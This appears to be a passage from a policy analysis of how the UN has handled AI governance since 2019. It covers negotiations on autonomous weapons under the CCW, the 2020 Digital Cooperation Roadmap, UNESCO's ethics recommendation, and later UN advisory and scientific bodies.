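In *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Support for starting negotiations grew during the expert group's final year. At the group's September 2025 session, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of moving ahead to negotiations, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported in *Group of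 Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's draft.

The experts had a mandate to agree on a "set of elements" for an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. They adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, the elements require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people must exercise both. They also include measures on responsibility and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life.

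The elements fall short of 3C. The Panel wanted humans to make life-and-death decisions as a matter of principle, whereas the elements treat human control as a means of obeying the law. A government that thinks a machine can obey the law with very little supervision could accept the elements. In den Bosch's summary also didn't mention the two additions that the ICRC had requested in August, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

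The experts argued over single words until the last week. The draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which would have extended 3C's demand for explanation to warfare. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Australia wanted "adequately" before some of these terms, while the UK preferred "sufficiently". The UK also suggested dropping "traceable", arguing that explainability covered nearly the same thing. Ukraine, which is using drones in a war, wanted the draft to keep tests in realistic simulations and to make reducing bias an obligation rather than a recommendation.

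Austria's delegate said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) attributes the weakening to the United States and Russia.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol to the CCW within 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, suggested finishing a draft protocol by 2028.

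On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained and five (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) voted against.

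An "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines, which the United States and Russia prefer, so not all of the 163 were voting for a treaty. Løvold cites a count of 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, from midway through the review conference. Even the lowest figure is a large majority of the CCW's 128 members.

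The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, announced that states had agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an instrument over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

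The mandate does not commit anyone to binding rules, as the Associated Press noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (NPR, 2026). The United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which commits China to very little.

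Guterres's target is therefore out of reach, and the experts have until 2028 to produce a text that the United States and Russia can still block. Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty would probably have stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would be unlikely to join.

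### The US–China understanding

The day before the conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries lead in AI, had reached a separate agreement in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

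Presidents Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" is a much weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves 180 names an hour is involved in every decision, even with little control over it.

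## The 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and the UN bodies that followed

Guterres replied to the Panel with the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), or Roadmap. In it, he clearly endorsed only one of 3C's demands, the rule on life-and-death decisions. The Roadmap's one concrete plan on AI was for a new advisory body, which the UN took more than three years to set up. By then, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a text that covers everything 3C asked for.

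### From the Panel's report to the Roadmap

After the Panel reported in June 2019, the UN Secretariat contacted member states and more than 300 organisations. Fabrizio Hochschild, Guterres's Special Adviser on preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the process. More than 100 governments and organisations sent feedback, and some volunteered to lead or join further discussions.

The volunteers formed eight online roundtables. According to the United Nations' page on the Panel, these covered internet connectivity, digital public goods, digital inclusion, help desks, human rights, AI, trust and security, and the structure of global cooperation. Recommendation 3C had its own roundtable, while 3A and 3B shared one. "Champions" coordinated each group and "key constituents" contributed expertise. The groups were to discuss whether and how to take the recommendations forward.

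The AI roundtable first met on 16 December 2019. Its champions then were Finland, France, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from AI), UN Global Pulse (the Secretary-General's data innovation initiative) and Hochschild's office. UNESCO joined later. In July 2020, Guy Ryder described UNESCO as a co-champion of 3C at a meeting of senior UN officials that he chaired, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). Geographic diversity was one of the criteria for choosing champions, but both governments among them were European.

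ICT4Peace, which had earlier warned the Panel about the word "autonomous", took part as a key constituent. Its representative, Daniel Stauffacher, urged the group to start from the principles for responsible AI that companies, academics and governments had already written, and pointed to three studies that analysed more than 80 of them. He also suggested looking at cases where countries had jointly applied "smart regulations". He reminded the group that ICT4Peace wanted the UN to become an "anchor of ethics" for AI and to consider how it could oversee algorithms.

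ICT4Peace had also proposed a UN-level body to set principles for responsible research and coordinate their implementation. Most of these suggestions concern which institutions should govern AI, and they include little detail on how to make a system explainable or what a certificate should cover. The Roadmap has the same emphasis.

### What the Roadmap kept

The Roadmap is dated 29 May 2020, and Guterres presented it on 11 June. Seven of its 96 paragraphs appear under headings on AI. He began with a forecast that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022, then warned of dangers such as lethal autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which 3C does not mention.

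Guterres wrote that 3C had "elicited hundreds of responses", but earlier in the same document he reported just over 100 replies on all the recommendations. He may have counted separate comments, or remarks made at the roundtable, but he did not explain the figure. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of how many governments and organisations responded.

He then described three gaps. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent AI forums, no common platform brought together the more than 160 existing sets of AI principles, and public bodies needed more expertise to oversee the technology. These are problems with how the world discusses and governs AI, and the UN could solve the first two without changing anything for the refused loan applicant. More expertise would help her somewhat, since a regulator with no technical staff can do little with an audit.

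In response, Guterres proposed an advisory body of governments, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. It would give guidance on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". It could also share best practices and the work of other UN entities.

| Demand in 3C | Its fate in the Roadmap |
|---|---|
| Systems whose decisions people can explain | Appears only in the footnote that restates 3C |
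| Human accountability for their use | Appears only in the same footnote |
| Audits and certification | The advisory body could "exchange views" on standardisation and compliance |
| Standards from multi-stakeholder and multilateral work | The advisory body would include governments and others, but would not set standards |
| No delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines | Endorsed, and linked to Guterres's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
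| Cooperation on transparency and non-bias | The advisory body, plus a warning that AI must not worsen discrimination |

Guterres endorsed the rule in a narrower sense. He wrote that it matched his call for a weapons ban and noted that states were already discussing the matter under the CCW. He did not mention civilian decisions, such as which patients get a ventilator.

### Duties or a forum

Guterres can be criticised for replacing a list of demands with a forum for discussion. His defenders can reply that the UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer, with no power to impose duties on states, let alone companies. Recommendation 3C also did not say who should carry it out, so he had no clear duties to drop.

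The reply is correct about the law, but it doesn't explain the Roadmap's contents. In the passage on human rights, Guterres called on governments to put those rights at the centre of their technology laws, and on technology leaders to take "clear, company-specific actions" to protect privacy. He could also have called on them to explain automated decisions and submit to audits, though neither request would have been legally binding either. He had some influence over the UN's own agencies, and the Roadmap includes a plan for guidance on how they should assess the human rights effects of new technology.

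A better defence is that more than 160 sets of principles already existed, so another appeal would have achieved little, whereas the UN was unusually well placed to bring in the countries that other forums had left out. This argument is fairly persuasive for explanation and accountability, which many of those principles already covered. It is weaker for audits and certification, because respondents in 2019 had thought detailed proposals premature, and a UN plan to develop some would have added something new.

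### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's member states had asked it to draft a global standard on AI ethics in November 2019, six months before the Roadmap, so the project owed little to Guterres's reply or the roundtable. An expert group published a first draft in May 2020. Officials from across the UN discussed it at the meeting Ryder chaired in July, and several wanted a bolder text, according to the report from the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination. They suggested that the text should say the world needed a stronger legal framework and should give more weight to accountability and transparency. Some regarded companies as "duty bearers".

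They also asked for definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence". UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos answered that some of these terms might have no agreed definition even within the UN, and that trying to define them could distract from the main purpose.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under its principles, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a named member of staff who can review and correct it. This gives the loan applicant the appeal that the Panel left out of 3C. The principles also state that responsibility and liability should always rest with the people or organisations involved, according to their role in the system's life cycle. The vendor and the lender therefore could not blame the software, though they could still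 dispute which of them was liable.

The Recommendation also calls for audits, impact assessments and protection of whistle-blowers. It encourages governments to consider certification schemes whose level of audit depends on how sensitive the use is. It adopts the Panel's rule on life and death decisions almost word for word but adds "as a rule", without specifying the exceptions.

It is therefore a fuller version of 3C, and governments have accepted it, but it is not binding. Members report to UNESCO on what they have done. UNESCO helps them assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI, but does not test the systems that banks and hospitals buy. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

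The Recommendation did influence the UN itself. The officials at the July 2020 meeting supported the idea of a joint working group on AI, and in September 2022 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed principles for their own use of AI. These include explainability, accountability and human oversight, and AI systems should generally not make life-and-death decisions. An agency that uses software to decide who receives food aid therefore has clear principles to follow, but the agencies have to enforce them on themselves.

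### The Envoy on Technology and the three-year delay

The Roadmap also promised an Envoy on Technology, who would advise the UN's leaders and be the first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society. The role includes coordination but no authority to demand an explanation from a company or order an audit.

Guterres appointed Hochschild in January 2021, but the UN put him on leave within days pending an investigation. An acting head ran the office until 10 June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Gill knew 3C well from co-leading the Panel's secretariat, and he had chaired the early meetings of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. His office has since become the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

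The UN had no permanent Envoy for more than sixteen months, which must account for some of the delay in creating the advisory body. However, another sixteen months passed between Gill's appointment and the body's creation in October 2023. The pandemic occupied the UN for much of the period, and in 2021 Guterres proposed negotiating a Global Digital Compact, a much larger task that gave Gill's office plenty of other work.

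The main reason is probably that few governments treated AI as urgent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Guterres announced in June 2023 that he would set up the advisory body, he spoke of alarm about generative AI, which produces text and images, and did not present the body as a delayed part of the 2020 plan. If this is right, the Roadmap gave the UN a plan it could use later, but did not create enough pressure to carry it out.

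### The advisory body and *Governing AI for Humanity*

The advisory body had 39 members. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google. The other members included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, officials from several governments, and critics of the industry such as Abeba Birhane, who has audited the large datasets used to train models. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim had worked on UNESCO's draft, and Gill was also a member. The members served as individuals, as the Panel's had, although the Roadmap had envisaged governments and companies as participants.

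*Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Two of these also appear in the Roadmap, but the 2024 report added better evidence. It examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none.

Their proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a network for building expertise. The most relevant to 3C was an "AI standards exchange", which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. The register would help auditors, who need agreed criteria, but the exchange would not examine any systems itself. The members also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet.

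### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body's report. The Future of Life Institute, one of 3C's champions, had tried to influence the Compact by consulting 41 people from 25 organisations. Its *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* has sections on explainability and accountability, and separate lists of commitments for the UN, regulators, independent third parties, and those who design, develop and deploy AI, a division of responsibilities that 3C lacked.

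The Compact is much vaguer. Governments promise to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and urge standards organisations to work together. They also call on technology companies to develop accountability frameworks with "auditable public reports". This last request at least specifies who should act, but auditable reports need not actually be audited, and the companies can ignore the request.

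The Compact matters more politically than the Panel's report or the Roadmap because governments negotiated and adopted it. They also agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue that the advisory body recommended.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set out how both bodies would work and limited them to non-military AI. The only demand Guterres endorsed in 2020, as he interpreted it, is therefore outside their remit and remains with the CCW.

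The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Days later, in February 2026, Guterres presented the new bodies in a speech in India and argued that a few rich countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

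The scientists are to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. They could help with explanation and audits by assessing, for example, how reliable a model's written reasoning is, or how reliable test results are when the model may have recognised the test. Governments that cannot afford their own AI institutes would benefit most. But the scientists have no right to inspect a company's model, so they depend on what companies and outside testers publish.

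The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a platform for governments and others. Its mandate includes transparency, accountability, human oversight, open-source software and access to computing power. According to a United Nations transcript of the planning, the proposed format would have a government and another participant jointly chair each thematic discussion, which might open with short remarks from the scientists.

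The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, which transcribes the opening session, mentions thousands of participants and four groups of themes. The Dialogue was an advance on the situation Guterres had described in 2020 because any member state could take part.

The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), a submission to the Dialogue, asked for stronger ways to hold large technology companies accountable. It also suggested dedicated funding for regional "audit infrastructure" in developing countries, which auditors could adapt to local conditions. This is among the more practical ideas brought to the UN on 3C's subject. An auditor in Nairobi may know things that a firm in London would miss, such as which local records are unreliable or which surnames reveal ethnicity. Without funding, poorer countries will mostly have to accept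 certificates issued elsewhere.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further in a speech transcribed by the UN. He noted that new drugs undergo 10 to 15 years of trials and regulatory review before they reach the market, and asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI. Approval before sale is much stricter than the certification in 3C, which would monitor compliance but not necessarily keep uncertified systems off the market. The comparison is imperfect because many AI systems, unlike drugs, change after approval. Even a one-year review would usually finish after the model was obsolete.

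The Dialogue cannot adopt either proposal. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments or donors would have to fund any auditors. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, called the Geneva meeting a "critical convergence point" and recommended ways to strengthen later meetings. The next is due in New York in 2027.
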